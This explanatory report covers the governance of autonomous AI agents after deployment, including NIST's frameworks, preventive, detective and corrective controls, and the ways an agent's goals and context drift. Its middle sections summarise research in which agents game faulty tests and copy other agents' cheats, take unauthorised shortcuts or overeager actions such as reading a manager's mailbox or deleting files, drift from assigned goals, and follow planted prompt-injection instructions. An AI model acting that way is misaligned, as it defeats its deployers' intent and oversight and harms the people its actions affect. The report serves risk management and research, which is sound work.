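# Governing autonomous AI systems whose context and objectives change after deployment

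## Autonomous systems, risk-management frameworks and controls

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it plan and use tools to pursue a goal. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, search records and move money. Governing an agent means deciding what it may do, making someone accountable for that decision, and enforcing it at runtime, when the system is operating rather than being designed or tested.

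Most established risk-management methods start from a written description of the system's purpose, users and setting. For an agent, that description can become outdated within weeks, or within a single task. The deployer (the organisation using the agent, often not its developer) can give it a new goal, tool or data source at any time, and the agent can set itself intermediate goals that nobody wrote down.

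### What an agent consists of

Most present-day agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or change a database on its own, so the surrounding software runs a loop that lets it use tools. The software first gives the model standing instructions, the current goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools. The model then returns either an answer or a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, a time or cost limit is reached, or someone stops it.

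A tool is anything the software can call on the model's behalf, such as a search engine, a calendar, a payment system or another agent. Memory includes the record of the current task and, in many agents, notes kept from one task to the next. Because of these notes, an agent may behave differently in March than it did in January, even if the model has not changed. Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that other systems check before granting the agent access. They largely determine what the agent can do. For example, an agent cannot delete a customer's record if its credentials permit only reading.

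Different people usually control these parts, and each can change the system without seeing all of it. The developer updates the model, the deployer's engineers add tools, an IT department issues credentials, and a manager in another department rewrites the instructions.

Suppose a telephone company approves an agent to answer customers' billing questions. The risk assessment covers an agent that can read invoices and write replies, and it lists a wrong answer as the worst outcome. An engineer later connects the agent to the payment system so that it can refund obvious overcharges immediately. A few months after that, a manager instructs it to reduce complaints. Each change is sensible on its own, and neither alters the model. Together they let the agent spend the company's money and give it a goal it can meet by doing so, since a refund settles most complaints whether or not they have merit.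 The risk assessment still covers only an agent that answers questions.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) told its examiners in November 2026 that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on how advanced the technology is. The billing agent moved up a class under these criteria on the day it gained access to payments. The OCC offers the criteria as an illustration for examiners, not as a rule for banks.

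### Four NIST documents with similar names

A risk-management framework is a published method for finding the risks in what an organisation does, judging how serious they are, deciding which to accept, acting on the rest and checking whether the action worked. The organisation sets its own risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept in pursuit of its aims.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes several documents in this field, and readers often confuse four of them.

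| Document | Subject | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0, January 2023) | Risks that AI systems pose to people, organisations and society | An organisation gets a set of outcomes to work towards, in four groups: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. |
| Risk Management Framework (SP 800-37, first issued in 2010) | Security and privacy of federal information systems | A responsible official decides whether a particular system may operate. |
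| Security and Privacy Controls (SP 800-53) | Security and privacy of information systems | An organisation gets a catalogue of individual safeguards from which to choose. |
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) | Cybersecurity across a whole organisation | An organisation gets a profile of its present cybersecurity and of the state it wants to reach. |

The first two documents have nearly identical titles but differ greatly in practice. Under SP 800-37, a federal agency prepares, categorises the system by the harm a breach could do, selects and implements controls, has them assessed, and then seeks an authorisation to operate, which an official can refuse. Once the system is authorised, the agency monitors the controls. Authorisations typically last up to three years, a long time for the billing agent, although NIST also allows ongoing authorisation without that fixed cycle. The AI RMF has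 no authorisation step. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes itself as voluntary, independent of sector and "use-case agnostic", and an organisation can adopt as much of it as it likes. A company that reports following "the NIST framework" may therefore mean that an official examined a system and accepted its risks, or only that its staff worked through a list of desirable outcomes.

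SP 800-53 is the catalogue of controls used in the selection step of SP 800-37. An agency starts from a baseline set of controls and tailors it, sometimes with an overlay, which is a ready-made adjustment of the catalogue for a particular technology or setting. Overlays are one way to apply the catalogue to AI. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) reported that it had published a draft outline of AI overlays that January.

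The Cybersecurity Framework can also be confused with the AI RMF, because both have a function named Govern. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Framework's other five functions as Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. These concern attacks on and failures of an organisation's information systems. The AI RMF also covers harm that involves no breach, such as when an agent works as its engineers intended but treats some customers unfairly.

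A federal tax office with its own billing agent might use all four. It would use the AI RMF to work out whom the agent could harm and how the office would find out. It would follow SP 800-37 in deciding whether to permit the system to run, and draw on SP 800-53 for specific safeguards such as least privilege, which means granting only the access the current task needs. It would use the Cybersecurity Framework to fit the agent into the office's overall defences. The frameworks overlap enough that NIST (2026) included an overview of its main ones, and of how they relate, in a draft security handbook for executives that October.

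Only the AI RMF was written for AI from the start. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, "for a given set of objectives", generate outputs that influence real or virtual environments. That phrase fits the billing agent as the company first approved it, but fits less well once the agent is breaking "reduce complaints" into steps it chooses itself. The framework does not exclude such systems, since the same passage allows for varying levels of autonomy. NIST also warns there that data can change over time and that complex settings make failures hard to detect. Judging how far the framework's individual provisions help an organisation handle a change of objective needs a closer reading of the text.

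In its roadmap for the AI RMF, NIST says it still needs to produce guidance on developing reasonable risk tolerances and ways to measure whether the framework is effective. A company with a billing agent therefore gets no official help in deciding how many mistaken refunds are too many, and its adoption of the framework is weak evidence that its risks have fallen.

### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

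Decisions made under a risk-management framework take effect through controls, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or correct unwanted events. Controls are usually sorted by when they act relative to the event.

- A *preventive control* stops the event from happening. The payment system might reject any refund above $50 that arrives under the agent's credentials.
- A *detective control* reveals that the event has happened or is under way. An alert might go to the finance team when refunds in one hour exceed the usual daily total.
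- A *corrective control* limits or repairs the damage. Staff might revoke the agent's credentials, reverse the payments and restore the previous instructions.

The categories describe what a measure does on a given occasion, so one mechanism can belong to more than one. For example, revoking credentials corrects a run of bad refunds and also prevents another. The OCC makes similar distinctions under different names. It puts measures that may prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions under "Control", and the ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate failures under "Resilience". In the Cybersecurity Framework, Protect corresponds roughly to prevention, Detect to detection, and Respond and Recover to correction.

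The right mix of preventive, detective and corrective controls depends on how fast the agent acts and whether anyone can undo what it does. An agent can issue several hundred refunds before an employee opens an alert. If the company can reverse the refunds, slow detection causes some financial loss and embarrassment. But no corrective control can retrieve customers' bank details once the agent has emailed them to strangers, so the company has to rely on prevention. However, preventive controls can block legitimate actions. A $50 refund limit, for example, stops the agent from repaying a customer whom the company overcharged by $200, so someone has to handle that case.

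### The AI RMF under revision

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, and it is still the current text. NIST calls it a living document and has added to it through profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or sector. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a profile on critical infrastructure.

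The same page carries a notice that NIST is revising version 1.0, partly because the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics concerns autonomy, tools or change after deployment. NIST's presentation of March 2026 still listed the revised framework as future work, and no draft appears to have been public by 6 December 2026. It is unknown whether NIST will also add material on agents, and an organisation writing its policy today has only the 2023 text to work from.

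NIST has meanwhile worked on agents outside the framework. By March 2026 it had received about 400 responses to its questions about agent security, including how to constrain and monitor an agent's access after deployment, and it listed guidelines on the subject as forthcoming. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. These efforts deal mainly with security, so they will help deployers more with attacks on an agent than with an agent that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal.

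### "Super intelligence" in US government documents

That November draft uses the term "Agentic SI Systems" for AI agents, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The change stems from an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes keep the old wording. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so it covers the same systems.

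Researchers and AI companies typically use "superintelligence", written as one word, much more narrowly than the OCC uses "SI", to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The OCC's guidance on "agentic SI" covers agents that a bank can deploy today, and its example of a simple rules-based agent would not meet the usual definition of superintelligence.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and studies agent security, was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, however, the centre asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven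 Uplift* (2026).

Usage remains mixed. NIST's topic page is now titled "Super intelligence" but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name, and Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for federal guidance on agents therefore needs both terms, since documents from before the federal order use "AI" and many later ones use "SI" for the same technology. The following sections use "AI", except in official names and quotations.

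## How a deployed system's context and objectives change

An agent's operating context consists of the users, data, tools, permissions, other systems and physical or legal setting in which it acts. The engineer who connected the telephone company's billing agent to the payment system changed that context. An agent's objective is what it is currently trying to achieve, including any subgoals it has set itself. The manager who told the billing agent to reduce complaints changed its objective. The engineer and the manager could each have told the risk team, but many other changes are not made by a person.

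| Cause | What changes | Who can see it | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users or data shift | The requests and records that reach the agent | Anyone who compares present inputs with earlier ones | Usually nobody |
| Model update | The agent's behaviour in general | The developer, and the deployer if it tracks versions | The developer; the deployer often only by contract |
| New tool or permission | What the agent is able to do | Whoever issues the access | That person, who may not know the agent's other powers |
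| Accumulated memory | What the agent carries from earlier work | Anyone who reads its notes | Nobody, note by note |
| New instruction | The assigned goal | The person who gave it | That person, with or without authority |
| Subgoals | The steps towards the goal | Anyone who reads the agent's plan | The deployer, by implication |
| Prompt injection | The goal, to suit an attacker | The attacker, and often not the user | Nobody with authority |
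| Gradual departure | The goal that the agent's actions serve | Someone who reviews many actions together | Nobody |
| Influence of other agents | The goal, or the means the agent treats as allowed | Anyone who reads the agents' shared records | Nobody, though an automatic check may appear to |

### Data drift and concept drift

Machine learning has two established terms for a system whose surroundings have moved away from its test conditions. Let X stand for an input, such as a customer's message together with the invoice, and Y for the correct answer. P₀ gives probabilities at the time of the assessment and Pₜ at a later time t. How often a given input and correct answer occur together depends on two factors:

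P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

*Data drift* is a change in the inputs, Pₜ(X) ≠ P₀(X), while the correct answer to any given input stays the same. For the billing agent, this happens when the company buys a rival and thousands of business customers start asking about contracts the agent has never handled. *Concept drift* is a change in the correct answers, Pₜ(Y | X) ≠ P₀(Y | X). If a regulator bans a late fee from June, an invoice that includes the fee is wrong even though an identical one was correct in May. Some writers use "data drift" loosely for both. Monitoring can detect many of these changes with statistical tests.

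Neither definition includes a goal. The agent's behaviour is a separate quantity, π(A | X, G), the probability that it takes action A given input X and goal G. After the manager's instruction, the same customers send the same messages about the same invoices, and the correct charge on each invoice is unchanged, so P(X) and P(Y | X) stay the same. The agent pays out more refunds because G has changed.

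The two terms can be stretched to cover this case, but only partly. If X includes the agent's instructions, which the model reads as text, then a new instruction counts as data drift. But a test for data drift measures how unusual the text is, so an oddly worded greeting may score higher than a new goal. If Y means "the action the company now wants", re-tasking counts as concept drift. That is a fair description of an authorised change, but not of an agent that departs from its goal unprompted. In that case the company still wants the same actions as before, so P(Y | X) is constant and only π has changed.

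### Model updates, new tools and accumulated memory

A developer can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's instructions. Whether tests before and after the update reveal a change in behaviour depends on how the deployer runs them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured how fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, shifted a model's dispositions. After fine-tuning at a 75% harmful setting, a measure of self-interest moved by 21 percentage points when the model answered immediately, but by only 5 points when it first produced 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word). At the 100% setting, the same amount of reasoning reduced the shift from about 40 points to about 20. A deployer that tests an update only with reasoning switched on could miss most of the change, which would then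 appear if the deployer reduced reasoning to save money.

A new tool or permission expands what the agent can do, even before its behaviour changes. This is the easiest change to see because someone has to grant the access. However, that person has seldom approved the combination of the new access with the access the agent already had.

A system's memory can change without anyone deciding to change it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a long task nears that limit, the surrounding software usually asks the model for a summary, discards the record and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three rules in a programming task: do not copy the reference program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation.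 The rules appeared only in the opening message. The software asked the model to keep constraints, but the first summary still omitted 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, because each summary built on the last and nothing restored a lost rule. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules on average, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The same researchers took 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions and checked which survived the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest context windows had task scores that hardly depended on how early compaction began. A manager who checks only whether the work gets done could therefore miss the lost instructions.

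It is less clear whether losing a rule leads an agent to break it. Some agents in the programming task did cheat, but they started before the first compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes the deletion of text by compaction from a model's weaker use of text in the middle of a long record, and describes how an attacker could bias a summary so that it omits a legitimate rule. It proposes pinning constraints so that they survive compaction.

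### New instructions and subgoals

A user who changes an agent's task approves the change by making it, but the agent may not carry it out well. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared conversations in which users revised their requests partway through with control conversations that had the same number of turns and similar message lengths. Agents scored 0.469 with revisions and 0.734 without. They scored 0.778 when the whole request came in a single message, so conversation length does not explain most of the drop. The comparison cannot show which kinds of revision lowered scores, and scores rose on one family of tasks. Still, a deployer that tests only fixed requests will probably overestimate how well its agent serves people who change their minds.

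The agent also sets objectives of its own, with the deployer's tacit consent. The survey *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a planner, which may be a model or a fixed policy, that breaks the goal into steps for the agent to carry out. Someone who approves the goal "answer this customer's question" implicitly approves looking up the invoice, but nobody has approved the full list of steps, which may not exist until the agent is halfway through.

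### Instructions planted by an attacker

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. It works because agents generally combine their developer's instructions and the task's data into one input, with no dependable boundary between them. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, such text can arrive through web pages, documents, tool outputs, the agent's stored memory or messages from other agents. An instruction saved to memory can remain there after the task ends.

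The US government's best-known measurements come from CAISI's *Technical Blog* of January 2025. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent carries out an ordinary task in a simulated office, travel, messaging or banking environment and encounters a planted instruction along the way. The agent ran on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. In the office environment, the strongest attack already in the test succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model and tried them on held-back tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Both figures are for the same model, so the difference shows how much a fixed set of known attacks can understate the risk from an attacker who adapts.

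Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts, and an attacker can make many more attempts than that against an agent that reads incoming email all day.

A larger test followed in 2026. Dziemian (2026), writing in March for the competition's organiser, Gray Swan, reported that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models without the user noticing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms that at least one attack succeeded against every model. With so many attempts, one success per model is a low threshold, and it doesn't show how often an ordinary deployment would fail. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Attacks succeeded far more often against some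 models than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

NIST's draft classification of attacks on agents, Special Publication 2400-102, should give deployers shared names for these events. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST has added a separate index of attacks on agents.

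### Gradual departure from the assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the test that later work has extended. An agent managed a simulated investment fund with one stated goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. It received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never instructed it to switch. In some runs, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal first and recognise when to return to its main one.

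The score compares how the agent spent its money with and without interference. Let φ₀ be the share of the available budget that it put into stocks suited to its assigned goal in an undisturbed run, and φ₁ the share in the test run:

drift through action = max(0, φ₀ − φ₁)

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly when undisturbed and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, measures the share of the portfolio still in the wrong stocks after the temporary goal has ended.

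All four models drifted in at least some conditions. With a plainly worded profit goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With an emissions goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply, but did not remove it when the agent had to switch back from a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly after 64. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action, buying the right new stocks but keeping the wrong old ones.

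Arike and colleagues also tested possible causes. Replacing the temporary phase with meaningless filler of equal length produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. Filling the record with examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies produced more drift. This suggests that the models were continuing their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

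Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment on models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original pressure, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over the task, with its full record, from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model that had already drifted. Several of the newer models continued the drift. After a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Others identified the correct goal but did not sell the old holdings. A company that hands a half-finished task to a better model may therefore pass on the earlier model's mistake.

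Results varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered well after a takeover. An agent may also not adopt authorised changes made to its instructions midway through a task. In another experiment, the researchers reversed the goal in the agent's standing instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched to the new one.

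Agents can drift towards safer behaviour as well as riskier behaviour. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a standing rule and twelve programming requests, with comments in the code arguing against the rule. Under a rule that favoured speed over security checks, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from a rule protecting privacy when comments argued for more useful data. Each condition had only ten runs. An operator may be glad that an agent refuses to skip a security check, but nobody approved the departure from the rule, and anyone able to edit the code could exploit the same tendency by inventing a security concern.

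Goal drift is hard to catch while a system is running because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, it builds up from actions that each look plausible. The repair depends on the kind of failure. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes a goal that has disappeared from the agent's later context from one that is still there but is no longer connected to the thing it concerns. Restating the goal should help if it has disappeared, but may do little for an agent that still has the words "refund this customer" in its context and has lost track of which customer.

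### The influence of other agents

Agents that work in teams read each other's output, so one agent's departure from its intended objective can become part of another's context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with models from several developers. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

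Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

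Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The 94% figure comes from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which most of the experiments used. The other OpenAI models also cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat, though the size of the increase varied. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

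Catching the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated too. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning to justify cheating. The automatic check's acceptance worked like an approval, even though the company running such a team would say that nobody had approved cheating.

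The cheating did not spread everywhere. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that kept cheating and 64 honest agents. When submissions had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. On a second problem in those networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates do not apply directly to billing or office work.

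Other studies suggest that the effect is not limited to this design, though the ranking of models may be. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to exploit their graders and found that these models could induce stronger ones to do the same. Vaid notes that in Hu and colleagues' tests Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more than GPT-5.5, roughly the reverse of Vaid's own ranking. A deployer therefore cannot assume that choosing a particular developer's models will prevent the effect.

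Cheating can also start without a researcher introducing it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the automatic checker accepted a trivial statement. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and the team soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

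Outside a controlled experiment, it is harder to establish how much one agent influenced another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of the apparent spread may be due to such agents finding the same board. The foundation applies similar reasoning to an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which a later section covers.

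### An unforeseen route to the assigned goal

Suppose the billing agent, told to reduce complaints, finds that most of them concern one confusing line on the invoice. It has access to the invoice template, so it rewrites the line. Complaints fall, and customers understand their bills. Nobody foresaw or asked for the rewrite. Has the agent's objective changed?

The assigned goal has not changed. The agent has a new subgoal, but agents are meant to adopt subgoals, and a deployer that treated each one as a change of objective would have to reassess the system constantly. The agent may, however, have left its task scope, meaning the actions and resources that the operator intends it to use for the present task. Users seldom write that scope down. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studied agents that finish a harmless task but also take actions that make sense for the goal and that the user never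 authorised, such as deleting an old settings file. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which summarises those experiments, removing an explicit statement of scope from the instructions raised the rate of such actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%.

Capable agents may be especially prone to overstepping their authority. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for useful background. No attacker was involved. Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs. The model that overstepped least, at 3%, completed only 27% of its tasks, so it may have overstepped less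 because it did less. Because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents, these rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. At least one run succeeded without overstepping on 86% of the tasks analysed, so overstepping was usually avoidable.

There is no accepted test for telling a good adaptation from a bad one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes it as an open challenge to distinguish an agent that reorders its priorities after new intelligence from one that optimises for a wrong reading of its commander's intent. NIST's request for information on agent security, in the Federal Register (2026), lists specification gaming among the risks. An agent games its specification when it satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose, as the billing agent does when it refunds customers whose bills were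 correct.

A deployer can act without settling what the agent is "really" trying to do. It can check whether the agent used only the data, tools and authority meant for the task, and whether the result serves the purpose behind the goal. An action can pass one check and fail the other. The rewritten invoice serves the purpose but goes outside the task, while a $30 refund to someone who owed the money uses a tool the engineer supplied for refunds but defeats the purpose. Software can check many limits on access before an action takes effect, but judging whether the result serves the purpose takes someone who knows why the company wanted fewer complaints.

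## What NIST's AI Risk Management Framework asks of a changing system

The Core, the central part of the AI RMF, lists 72 outcomes for an organisation to work towards. NIST groups them into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. Under Map, staff establish what a system is for and where it will run. Under Measure, they test and monitor it, and under Manage, they act on the risks they find.

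Twelve outcomes in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) are most relevant to a system that changes after deployment. The middle column below condenses their wording. NIST lets each organisation decide what form its evidence takes, so the last column applies each outcome to the telephone company's billing agent.

| Outcome | What NIST asks for | What the agent's deployer would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Planned monitoring and periodic review, with clear roles and a set frequency | A review calendar with named reviewers |
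| Govern 1.6 | A way to keep an inventory of AI systems | An entry giving the agent's owner, model version, instructions, tools and credentials |
| Govern 1.7 | Safe procedures for retiring systems | Steps for revoking credentials, cancelling scheduled tasks and clearing memory |
| Map 1.1 | Documented purposes, users, settings and assumptions | A dated statement of the goal, of who may change it and of what the agent cannot do |
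| Map 2.2 | Documented knowledge limits, and how people will use and oversee the output | A list of untested cases and of what the agent should do when it meets one |
| Map 3.5 | Defined, assessed and documented human oversight | A named approver for each class of action, with evidence that the approver catches errors |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring of the system and its components in production | Logs of tool calls, instructions and memory as well as replies |
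| Measure 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation, risk within tolerance and safe failure | Test results for unfamiliar contracts and for a payment system that stops responding |
| Measure 3.1 | Regular tracking of existing, unanticipated and emergent risks | A risk register that a named person updates from production records |
| Manage 2.3 | Procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk | A plan that lets someone suspend the agent before anyone understands the fault |
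| Manage 2.4 | Mechanisms and assigned responsibility for deactivating a system | A tested off switch, a person with authority to use it and staff who can take over |
| Manage 4.1 | A working plan for monitoring after deployment | A route for customer appeals, and one change process for engineers and managers alike |

### What the deployer has to write down

The periodic review in Govern 1.5 covers "the risk management process and its outcomes", and each organisation decides how often to hold one. A company could reread its AI policy once a year and report that it had met Govern 1.5 without anyone reading the billing agent's current instructions. NIST does not tie the review to events such as the addition of a new tool, but an organisation can add such triggers itself, as a later section explains.

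The inventory in Govern 1.6 is more useful when its entries are detailed. The entry "billing assistant" would have stayed accurate through every change to the agent. An entry listing the agent's tools and credentials would have become outdated when the engineer connected the payment system, and anyone comparing it with the live system could have noticed.

Retiring an agent under Govern 1.7 takes more work than switching off a model that only makes predictions. The agent's credentials for a payment system, for example, keep working until someone revokes them, and its notes may contain customers' details. NIST asks that retirement not increase risk, but the deployer has to find the remaining credentials and notes on its own.

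Map 1.1 is the most useful of the twelve for catching a change, because it covers assumptions as well as purposes. If the company had recorded the assumption that the agent cannot spend money, the new payment connection would have contradicted it, and a reviewer could have noticed without knowing anything about language models. NIST's guidance on the Map function also tells organisations to consider unknown contextual factors and "how AI system changes connect to impacts".

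Map 2.2 fits agents less well. The phrase "knowledge limits" suits a system whose worst failure is a wrong answer, but the payment connection expanded the billing agent's authority without changing its knowledge. Map 3.3, which calls for a documented application scope, fits better, though it does not mention tools or permissions. Map 3.5 requires the organisation to assess its human oversight as well as define it, so naming an approver is not enough. It does not specify whether that person reviews an action before or after the agent takes it.

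### What the deployer has to watch and be ready to do

Anything Map missed is also missed in Measure 2.4, which covers the system's functionality and behaviour "as identified in the MAP function", and in Measure 2.6, which applies the same phrase to safety risks. The telephone company's assessment listed a wrong answer as the worst outcome. A monitoring team that followed it would track the accuracy of replies, which could stay high while refunds rose.

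Measure 3.1 covers unanticipated and emergent risks, so a risk does not need an earlier entry under Map. It suggests finding these risks by comparing a system's intended performance with its actual performance. A finance clerk who asks why refunds have tripled is making this kind of comparison.

Measure 2.6 also requires that a system can fail safely, particularly beyond its knowledge limits. For an agent partway through a task, the safe state is not always obvious. An agent that stops in the middle of a batch of refunds may pay some customers twice when it restarts, but if it continues, it may pay people who are owed nothing. The deployer has to decide which state is safe for each kind of task, then test whether the agent reaches it. Measure 2.6 also lists response times for failures among its safety metrics, the closest any of the twelve outcomes comes to a speed requirement.

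Under Manage 2.3 (NIST, 2023), the response to an unknown risk starts when someone identifies it, so the provision sets no limit on how long the risk can go unnoticed. Manage 2.4 covers deactivating systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", but people would disagree about the billing agent's intended use. The manager intended to reduce complaints, and succeeded, while the risk team intended an agent that answers questions. Unless the company has settled whose statement of intended use governs, the person who can deactivate the agent has no agreed reason to do so.

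Only Manage 4.1 mentions change management, as the last item in a list that includes appeals, incident response and recovery. For an agent, change management has to cover new tools added by engineers, new instructions from managers and model updates from the developer. In many companies, these changes go through separate departments or need no approval at all.

### An assessment of a system that no longer exists

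The main criticism of applying the framework to agents can be set out as an argument:

1. The framework depends on a documented purpose and context.
2. An agent's purpose and context can change between one action and the next.
3. Therefore the assessment describes a system that no longer exists.

NIST's text supports the first premise. NIST calls the outcomes of Map "the basis for" Measure and Manage, and adds that risk management is hard to perform without contextual knowledge. Map also informs the first decision on whether to go ahead with a system. The other functions do not depend entirely on Map, since Measure 3.1 can identify a risk that Map missed and most of Govern concerns the organisation rather than a particular system. But a deployer that gets Map wrong will probably test for the wrong things.

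The second premise is true of some changes but exaggerated for others. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an agent's risk profile shifts when its underlying model, tools, credentials or environment change. People or companies make most of these changes, usually over days or weeks. The changes that can happen between one action and the next are mostly the kinds from the previous section that need no decision by the deployer: a new subgoal, an instruction planted in an email, or a rule lost when software summarises the record.

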